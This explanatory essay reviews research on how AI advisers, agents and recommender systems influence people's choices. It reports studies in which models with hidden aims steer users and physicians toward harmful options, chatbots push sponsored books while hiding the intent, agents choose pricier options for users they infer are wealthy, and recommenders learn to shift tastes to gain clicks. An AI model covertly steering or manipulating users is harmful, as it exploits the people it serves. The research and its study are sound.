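That is about six of the eleven people against three of the fifty, a gap unlikely to be chance even in such small groups. However, 新智元 says the eleven chose to work without AI, so they weren't assigned by coin flip, and nobody can say how they would have done with an agent. People who turn down an AI agent might be less practised with modern tools, or less keen to put effort into a paid study. They might equally be unusually confident in their own skills, in which case the comparison would understate how much the agent helps.

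It is still plausible that the agent prevented many errors. Claude Code is good at writing statistical code, and a second reader often catches flaws like these. If so, the analysts had good reason to rely on it for work that can be checked. This may also have made them readier to accept its opinion on matters that nobody can check, especially since it gave both kinds of help in the same conversation and the same tone.

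### What the three views make of the trial

When the agent opposed a position the analyst had taken, the analyst resisted in 40% of cases. These analysts may have influenced the decisions, which would support the view that people and AI systems share them. But in 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and it is hard to see how the analyst could have changed the choice. Most of these decisions were joint only in the minimal sense that both parties took part.

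The trial is the best evidence so far for the steering view. It shows that an AI agent can determine most of a professional's judgement calls without lying or hiding an option. But influence counts as steering only if the person hasn't weighed it, and some of the analysts may have weighed the agent's argument. Even those analysts had a reason to object, since they didn't know that the researchers had tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would argue for. On Klenk's account, this would probably count as manipulation, because the researchers chose without regard to which option the analyst had more reason to take.

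The view that relying on AI can be autonomous fits this result less well than it fits the driver who always follows her navigation app because it has better traffic information. The analysts had no such reason to follow the advice on the four analytical decisions, because a coin flip contains no information about how to measure productivity. Each choice also moved the estimate by several points, and the board would act on the result. This weakens a possible defense of the view, that letting something else decide between two equally sound options does no harm. That defense would hold if the choice didn't matter, as with two equally quick roads to the airport.

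Their better reply is that an analyst could sensibly rely on the agent for code and make the judgement calls herself. The trial gives little evidence that many analysts divided the work this way, although nothing prevented them.

### Whether expertise protects people

IT之家 reports that none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence on analysts. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, so expertise may still help somewhat, but the result makes it unlikely that experts were largely immune.

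Expertise appeared to help more in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026). Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud as they worked on the same hiring assessment, one that a major US company uses, with the same AI agent. People who handed more over to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to break the work into parts and check what the agent produced, even though this meant finishing less of the assessment.

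These results are compatible. An expert's knowledge helps her notice an invalid solution, but it helps less when the agent proposes one of two sound methods, because there is no error to notice. Twenty people are too few to be sure, and talking aloud may itself have made some of them more careful.

Experts can also give good advice too little weight. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Relying on a system can also make skilled people less accurate. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) examined cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a small group, and if the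 researchers chose them by their unaided performance, some decline would be expected by chance. But it makes sense that the best readers would be harmed most by a tool that fails to mark a tumour they would have found themselves.

The same article describes an experiment on estate agents that involved no AI. Researchers gave agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, even though the agents averaged seven to nine years in the job. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. An expert can give plausible reasons for almost any valuation, which makes it easier for her to overlook the influence of the listed price.

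### Distrusting the adviser, and agreeing with its reasons

IT之家 reports that the analysts who trusted AI less weren't reliably harder to sway either, though fifty people are again too few to rule out a moderate difference. This conflicts less than it seems to with the research on algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured whether people would choose to use a model at all. A saver who would never ask an AI system about her pension may still find it hard to disregard its advice once she has heard it.

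*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines what people want from an adviser, separating agreement with the adviser's answer from agreement with its reasons. In the study, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, someone who cares more about the people close to her than about achievement might be deciding whether to accept a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. One chatbot tells her to refuse because she cares for her children by being present. Another also tells her to refuse, but because she will then be free for a bigger offer later. The third tells her to accept because the extra money will let her look after her family.

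People most often wanted to ask the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision and 8 points more than the one that shared both. This suggests that people want more than agreement from a machine. Many may want an adviser that understands what they care about and can still show them something new.

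Park and colleagues asked which of the three chatbots, if any, people would consult, allow to draft a message or allow to act for them in new situations. When the chatbot would do more than advise, people's preferences shifted by about 13 points towards the one that shared both their values and their decision. The share who wanted none of them rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. That seems reasonable, since a person can ignore advice she disagrees with but may not be able to undo an action.

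The experiment measured which adviser people picked, not whether they followed its advice. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people who chose the "opposing" adviser may have wanted the promotion all along. The result is still relevant to concerns about steering. A pension provider that wants to sell an expensive fund could have its assistant find out that a saver worries about her mother, then recommend the fund as the best way to provide for her mother. If people like advisers that appeal to people's values, the saver may welcome that advice more than an honest comparison of fees.

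### Conversations about private life

To find out how often AI advice goes badly wrong in people's private lives, researchers have to look at real conversations rather than experiments like these. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a person's beliefs about reality become less accurate, her value judgements stop being authentically hers, or she acts against her own values. The last two are close to a loss of authenticity.

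A user might suspect that his neighbours are watching him, and an AI system might enthusiastically confirm it. Another user might ask only about an argument over the dishes, and the system might call her boyfriend a manipulator. It might also write her entire breakup message, which she then sends unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues distinguished potential from actual disempowerment. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could plausibly distort what the user believes, values or does. Disempowerment counts as actual only if the text shows some sign that this happened, such as the user reporting that she sent the message they discussed and regrets it. The researchers used AI models to screen out conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and to grade the rest by severity. This was partly to avoid having people read private conversations.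 They checked the grades against human judgements.

Only about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. For value judgements the rate was 1 in 2,100, and for actions 1 in 6,000. Milder potential was much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, health and similar personal matters. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a system that behaved like this, about 77,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

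These figures are hard to compare with the trial's 86%, because they measure different things. If an agent honestly argued for one of two sound options and the user adopted it, the conversation would probably not count as disempowering. The low rates are reassuring about extreme cases, but they don't show that ordinary influence is rare. The models were also given only the conversation, so they missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again. And without a comparison group, nobody knows what the same people would have believed after talking to a friend, who might also have told them that the boyfriend was a manipulator.

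Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings fell below the average when there were signs that users had acted on the system's words or adopted its value judgements, and some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, as one would expect, since they had no reason to complain about claims they still believed.

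## Whether people notice the influence, and whether disclosure protects them

To test whether people notice an AI system's influence, researchers need to know which way the system is steering people. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the system a hidden aim. Some researchers have also tested disclosure, which means telling people that a system is influencing them or whose interest it serves.

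### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult one of three AI advisers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest chose how to deal with personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse products included a suspiciously cheap one with hardly any reviews, one over the budget, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription.

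Participants rated the options, talked with one of three advisers for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The first adviser was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same rule and a list of tactics, including flattery and false urgency.

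| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, products | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the adviser helpful, products | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, personal problems | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive, products | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
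| Mentioned an ulterior motive, personal problems | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to what people chose, so a company could steer people without teaching a system any tactics. The journal PNAS published a later version of the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that this version found shifts of up to 38 percentage points for products and 20 for personal problems. The Standard's newspaper article *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reports that people chose badly "five to eight times more often", but that range describes the odds, not how often people did so. In the table above, the share who switched to a harmful product roughly doubled.

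Each percentage in the table's last four rows is based on about 40 people. Of the 154 who had an adviser with a hidden aim, 23 mentioned an ulterior motive. The researchers looked for suspicions in answers to a general question about people's impressions and didn't ask about them directly. Some of the other 131 surely had doubts that they didn't write down. The decisions were also hypothetical, so a participant with doubts lost nothing by following the advice.

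Doctors may be no better at noticing the influence. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised neurocritical care cases to 225 physicians who worked in that field. Each physician used the same model twice, once when it was instructed to steer them towards correct options and once when it was instructed to steer them towards harmful ones. The share of harmful decisions was 2% with the first set of instructions and 49% with the second, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the model instructed to steer them towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected that it was systematically steering them.

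### A fund that is worse in every market

A saver choosing among sound funds has no single correct choice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) uses a choice between two funds in which one is correct, whatever the saver thinks about risk.

Both funds track the same index. A saver contributes $x$ in each period, the provider deducts a commission $\beta$ from every contribution, and at the end it takes a share $\alpha$ of the pot. She receives

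$$\text{payout} = (x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\,G$$

where $G$ is the growth that the market gives to each unit invested per period. Nobody knows $G$ in advance, but it is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which one pays more. One fund dominates the other if it pays more in every possible market.

Provider A takes 9% of the final pot and a commission of $c$. Provider B takes only 3% of the pot but charges $3c$. A is better when

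$$0.91(x-c) > 0.97(x-3c)$$

which simplifies to $2c > 0.06x$, or $x < 33.3c$. In the experiment, people received 100 units per period and $c$ was 2, so A was better for contributions below about 66.7. Before any growth, someone who contributes 45 has 39.1 left with A and 37.8 with B. Someone who contributes 100 has 89.2 left with A and 91.2 with B. The differences are small, and each provider has one fee that looks cheaper, which gives an adviser something true to say for either.

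The final sample had 3,700 people, including those who played advisers or the bank. Investors earned more if their fund paid more. They set their contribution before they saw the exact fees, so an adviser could affect only the choice of provider. A random draw then decided which provider the adviser would promote. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had the fees and the contribution. When the researchers asked it neutrally which provider was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests.

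In one version, the chatbot came from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which choice earned it. The human advisers were participants who could earn the same bonus, and investors knew about that too.

| Adviser | Chose correctly when it promoted the better fund | Chose correctly when it promoted the worse fund |
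|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any adviser, 63.7% of investors chose correctly. That share was 29 percentage points lower with a neutral chatbot that promoted the worse fund, and disclosing the bank's interest raised it by less than one point. The standard error implies a range for the disclosure effect from a decrease of about 7 points to an increase of about 9, so disclosure reversed at most about a third of the drop.

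The comparison between human advisers and the chatbot is less clear. Every human adviser had a disclosed bonus, so investors may have been warier of a person on commission than of a chatbot whose owner was on commission. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and when professionals promoted the worse fund, they did almost as much harm as the chatbot.

Investors who contributed 67 or more chose correctly 88% of the time unaided, but 48% of the time when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. They were more financially literate on average, though many may simply have picked the fund with the lower management fee, a rule of thumb that works for large contributions. That rule fails for smaller contributions, and 28% of the people who made them chose correctly unaided. A chatbot that promoted the right fund raised this to 74%, or to 86% if the chatbot came from the bank.

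The advice is therefore valuable to people who need it, provided that the adviser promotes the right fund often enough. Suppose the bank's chatbot promotes the better fund in a share $a$ of cases. Investors who consult it choose correctly more often than unaided investors if

$$90.0a + 35.2(1-a) > 63.7$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 52%. A bank that earns most from its most expensive funds might well fall short of that.

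Greubel and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. It didn't talk more often, since most investors in both groups sent only one or two messages. It mentioned fees somewhat more, in 91% of conversations against 81%, but neither the type of argument nor measures of style such as readability explained its advantage. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini grade each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without being told who had written it. The AI advisers averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Controlling for this grade reduced the chatbot's lead from 12 points to 2, but when the analysis also included the style measures, a lead of 6 points remained. This suggests that the chatbot argued better, but GPT-5 mini was grading its own writing and may have given its own style higher grades.

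### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a real book. A random fifth of the catalogue was "sponsored", so someone who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five leading AI models.

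Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
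| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first had little effect. The model influenced readers by promoting the book, and the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce that influence. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave roughly half of the readers with a sponsored book. Hiding the intent made the model harder to detect but also much less persuasive, so a company that wants to sell has some reason not to be too subtle.

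Readers could also swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept it fell by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion. Most of those who had kept their book passed the historical test of autonomy, which asks whether people accept how they came to want something. The group that saw sponsorship labels changed their minds just as often as the others, though they had known about the sponsorship all along. Perhaps they had not thought about what the labels implied for the conversation.

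*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of advertising in chatbots, found a similar problem. Most participants noticed the products but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. Disclosure lowered their trust in the chatbot and made them less inclined to take its suggestions, but only three people clicked the link that explained the advertising.

### Advice about right and wrong

In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Each participant first read an argument that ChatGPT had written for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it.

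Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made without it also leaned towards the argument they had read. Since that argument was assigned at random, participants as a group must have underestimated its influence. This is better evidence than a simple denial, because the researchers could compare what people said with the advice's actual effect.

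Krügel and colleagues found in *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022) that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning things about it that should have made them wary. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues studied whether advice makes people lie for money. Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest didn't increase honesty, and knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference. In VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*, the researchers suggest that an AI adviser can serve as a scapegoat. If so, disclosing that the advice comes from an AI wouldn't deter people who want an excuse to lie.

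Telling people that advice comes from an AI can affect their choices. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who had seen that the AI's advice was good preferred it in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know the source, and in 47% when they did. The disclosure made them discount good advice just because it came from an AI. People also can't tell from the label "AI" alone whether advice is biased.

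### Help with the writing

A writing assistant can influence people without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. It affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

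Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to issues such as the death penalty and fracking. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the work, which appeared in *Science Advances*. Across experiments with more than 2,500 people, opinions moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers' own summary reports that a majority of participants were unaware of the influence, a more careful claim than the "completely unaware" in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards stopped the shift.

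Similar suggestions had less effect when people only read them as a block of text, so the assistant's influence doesn't come only from showing people new arguments. One possible explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves, even if a machine proposed the words. That could also be why the warnings failed, since a writer warned about the assistant's bias may still not suspect a sentence that now looks like her own.

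### When people report no influence

Psychologists have argued for decades about what it means when people deny an influence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. The analysts who justified their decisions with the AI agent's arguments may have done something similar.

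Newell and Shanks objected in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that researchers in such studies often ask the wrong question, or ask it too late. The shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and may have preferred the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, they were right that they hadn't considered position. A saver who buys the first fund on a list might likewise truthfully say that she chose it for its low fee, though the order determined which low fee she saw first.

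The book experiment shows that asking people whether they noticed bias can badly underestimate how many knew they were being influenced. Readers in the labelled group had a warning and could see the labels, yet their average detection score was only 35%. Many of them must have known that the chatbot was promoting books but didn't call it bias, perhaps because they thought the books were good. In that group, at least, a reader's report of no bias can't be taken to mean that the reader didn't know about the promotion.

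But the same experiment shows that some people were swayed without reporting any bias. Without labels, persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 points over the chat that only listed those books first, yet 22% of readers reported any bias. Even if persuasion swayed all of them, it must also have swayed others who reported none, equal to about 12% of all readers. The true figure is probably higher, since some people who saw the bias would have resisted it. The swayed readers who reported no bias may still have noticed the sales talk and liked it.

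People may also hide an influence they are aware of. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer moral dilemmas. Some heard six people on a video call, all secretly working for the researchers, give answers that most participants would reject. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. Participants then answered aloud and filled in a private form. Among those who heard the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, so people often said things they didn't believe. In the two AI groups, the figures were 2.6% and 0.8%.

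When the AI gave reasons, it influenced people about as much as the human group did, so the low figures can't be explained just by people ignoring it. They suggest that people who follow an AI mostly aren't going against their private judgement, so their silence is less likely to be deliberate concealment. But a person who noticed the AI's influence and agreed with its reasons would also give matching answers.

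People can notice a tactic without noticing its effect on them. Stanford (2026) describes a study in which people discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI and became more convinced that they were in the right. The study's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, says that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred. Participants rated flattering and non-flattering systems as equally objective.

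People can also overestimate how much advice influenced them, so finding it convincing is no better a measure of influence than feeling unaffected by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people judged AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but those who talked with an AI donated about as much as those who talked with a person or got no advice. The average could hide real effects if the advisers pushed some people to give more and others to give less.

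### What disclosure can do

The best case for disclosure is that people can correct for a bias they understand. Suppose an app rates its owner's funds one star too high. A saver who knows this can subtract a star and lose nothing. But if the app gives all of its owner's funds five stars, the ratings can't help her tell the good ones from the bad, even if she knows the app's motives. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper in economics, makes the same point about an AI that tells people what they would like to believe. People who expect this can filter out the predictable slant, but they still learn less, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts.

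This limits what disclosure could have achieved in the fund experiment. The chatbot promoted a provider chosen by a draw, so its recommendation contained no information about which provider was better. Investors would have done best to ignore it, which would have returned them to 64%. Disclosure can help people rely on their own judgement again, but for those who made small contributions, that judgement was right only 28% of the time.

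Neither of the main experiments gave disclosure a fully fair test. Investors in the fund experiment had good reason to resist the chatbot, because the worse fund cost them money, but nobody told them which fund paid the bank. Readers in the book experiment saw exactly which books were sponsored, but those books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average and a reader lost little by taking one. A stronger notice would tell investors, before the chat starts, which fund earns the bank a bonus and how much that fund would cost them. This would give them a specific claim to check and a chance to seek advice elsewhere. The experiments show that vaguer notices have little effect. They also give some reason to doubt that a more specific notice would be enough, because the readers kept listening to a chatbot they knew was trying to sell them certain books.

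They are also evidence against the idea that disclosing an influence makes it harmless. A person can know that an adviser has an interest in what she decides and still not take that into account when she reads its argument. By the definition of steering used so far, she is then steered as much as someone who never knew.

Disclosure also depends on the company knowing about the influence. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 personal agents in 325,000 experiments on flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, even when the requests were identical. Nobody had instructed them to, and some did it even when the user asked for the cheapest option. They could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues)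 similarly found that models' advice on donations followed the models' own preferences without any instruction. A "Sponsored" label would not cover either case, because there is no sponsor. An honest notice would have to state that the agent tends to book more expensive flights for people it takes to be rich, and the company can write that only if someone has measured the tendency.

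## How recommender systems shape choices and tastes

An honest notice about a recommender system would be even harder to write, because the system influences people through thousands of small selections that don't look like advice, and it keeps changing as people respond to them. Knowing how the system builds a list helps in judging how it could affect someone's tastes.

### From millions of items to one screen

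Suppose the streaming service that led a listener from guitar bands to techno also offers millions of music videos. It has less than a second to choose which ones to show him.

A video recommender first uses quick methods to pick perhaps a thousand candidates, because running its best model on every video would take too long. These might be new videos from artists the viewer follows, videos popular among people with similar viewing histories, and videos that resemble what he watched yesterday. The recommender won't show him anything outside the thousand, however much he would have liked it.

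A recommender system uses a model to predict how a user would respond to each candidate item. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

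The system combines these predictions into a score for each item $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k w_k \, P_k(i)$$

Here $P_k(i)$ is the predicted chance of response $k$ (or, for viewing time, the predicted number of minutes), and $w_k$ is the weight that the company gives to that response. Say a click counts 1, a like 5 and each minute of viewing 0.5. The model predicts the following for two videos:

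| Video | Click | Like | Minutes | Score | Score if a like counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar documentary | 20% | 6% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Feud between two DJs | 40% | 2% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

For the same listener, the feud ranks above the documentary with the original weights, but the company can reverse that order by tripling the weight of a like.

Finally, the system sorts the videos by score and shows him the top few. His response becomes training data for the next version of the model, but those data cover only the videos he saw. If the model wrongly predicts that he dislikes folk music, the system may never show him any, and then it won't get the clicks that would correct the mistake.

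The system infers his wishes mainly from his behaviour. Klimashevskaia, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Recommender Systems*, distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings and likes, from implicit feedback, such as browsing history. He can also follow artists and perhaps press a "not interested" button. But the company decides how much each signal counts, and he usually can't tell the system that he wants to be in bed by eleven, or that he watched the feud and wished he hadn't. Milli and colleagues report that platforms rarely observe stated preferences of this kind, so they rank mostly by engagement. Even the accounts he follows partly reflect the system, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

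### What people click and what they would choose

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. They give the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

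Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one thoughtful. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. Once it is open, the impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and the thoughtful self decides only when the impulsive one doesn't act. The researchers treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

A simple version of the model shows why longer sessions can be good or bad news. Suppose a user wants to watch $n$ videos on average. Each of these is worth $v$ to her, and every video costs her 1 in time that she could have spent on something else. After each video, there is a chance $p$ that the impulsive self starts another. Once she has had enough, she therefore watches $p/(1-p)$ further videos on average, which cost her time and are worth nothing to her. This gives

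$$\text{session length} = n + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = n(v-1) - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $v$ is 3, the results look like this:

| Videos she wants | Chance that impulse starts another | Average session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 videos | 9 |
| 5 | 90% | 14 videos | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 24 videos | −9 |
| 10 | 50% | 11 videos | 19 |

A company can lengthen sessions by making its videos harder to stop watching or by offering more videos that a user wants to watch. If it judges versions of its app by session length, it will prefer one where she watches 14 videos and gains almost nothing over one where she watches 11 and gains a lot. If it raises the chance that she watches another video to 95%, a visit leaves her worse off, and she is better off never opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts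 without first cutting down. Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness would prefer the 14-video version if it used engagement to measure happiness.

What people want on reflection sometimes differs from what they want in the moment, and we can't tell from session length which desire kept them watching. This is true even though people's reflective judgment may not always be the better guide. Someone who says he wants documentaries but watches comedies, for example, may be underrating the good that comedies do him out of snobbery.

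Milli and colleagues looked for such a disagreement on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. This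 may not be true of other topics, such as jokes or football, because people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

### When it pays to change someone's tastes

These examples treat tastes as fixed. A system can sometimes get more clicks by changing them.

Suppose the streaming service shows the listener one of two items in each of ten rounds. He clicks on item A, a guitar track, 30% of the time, and on item B, a techno track, 25% of the time. But a single showing of B gives him a taste for it, and he clicks on it 40% of the time from then on. The expected number of clicks is

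$$\text{A every time: } 10 \times 0.30 = 3.0$$

$$\text{B every time: } 0.25 + 9 \times 0.40 = 3.85$$

A short-sighted system, which maximises the chance of a click on the next item, picks A. A long-sighted system, which maximises clicks over all ten rounds, picks B. It gives up 0.05 clicks in the first round and gains 0.10 in every later one, so it is ahead by the second round.

This calculation, like the formula for maximising clicks, leaves out whether B is good for him and whether he would accept how he came to like it.

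Platforms have been moving towards long-sighted recommender systems, often trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cite work on such systems led by YouTube and Meta, among others, and argue that the systems have an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some preferences may be easier to satisfy because more content suits them, or because people with strong tastes may engage more than those who are fairly neutral.

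In a test on simulated users, the long-sighted system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. But when the recommendations were scored by the preferences users had started with, the long-sighted system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Users would have got almost nothing out of the long-sighted system's recommendations by their original tastes, and engaged with them because the system had changed those tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less, so making a system short-sighted reduces the problem without removing it.

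*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this "user tampering". A system does it if it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have led it to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The long-sighted system in the example is tampering, since it would pick A if showing B didn't change the listener's tastes. The definition also covers a service that gradually introduces someone to opera, so the term describes a mechanism that may or may not be harmful.

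In one simulation, a recommender system showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers also programmed users to become more attached to their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side. The system learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. It first showed them centrist and left-wing articles to identify their leaning, then mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half of the session, these users had moved further left, and the system showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

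Rough arithmetic shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 clicks (7 × 0.3). If those seven raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, then showing her fifteen more left-wing articles yields 5.25 extra clicks (15 × 0.35).

However, a much cruder system earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with whichever source had done best. The learning system still settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it, which suggests that a company can't count on a system to find a harmless strategy just because one exists.

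Both simulations depend on assumptions about how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues say they set theirs up so that a long-sighted system would act on its incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that polarised their simulated users. The simulations show what a system can learn to do if people respond as assumed, but they can't show that people respond that way or that any company's recommender has learned to take advantage of it.

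### Ratings that pull people's own ratings

Experimental evidence indicates that recommendations can affect how much people say they like something. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments, two of which asked people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. The rating displayed by the recommender acted as an anchor, pulling people's own ratings towards it. The effect was linear, so doubling the distortion in the displayed rating roughly doubled its influence. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they weren't just repeating a number they had just seen.

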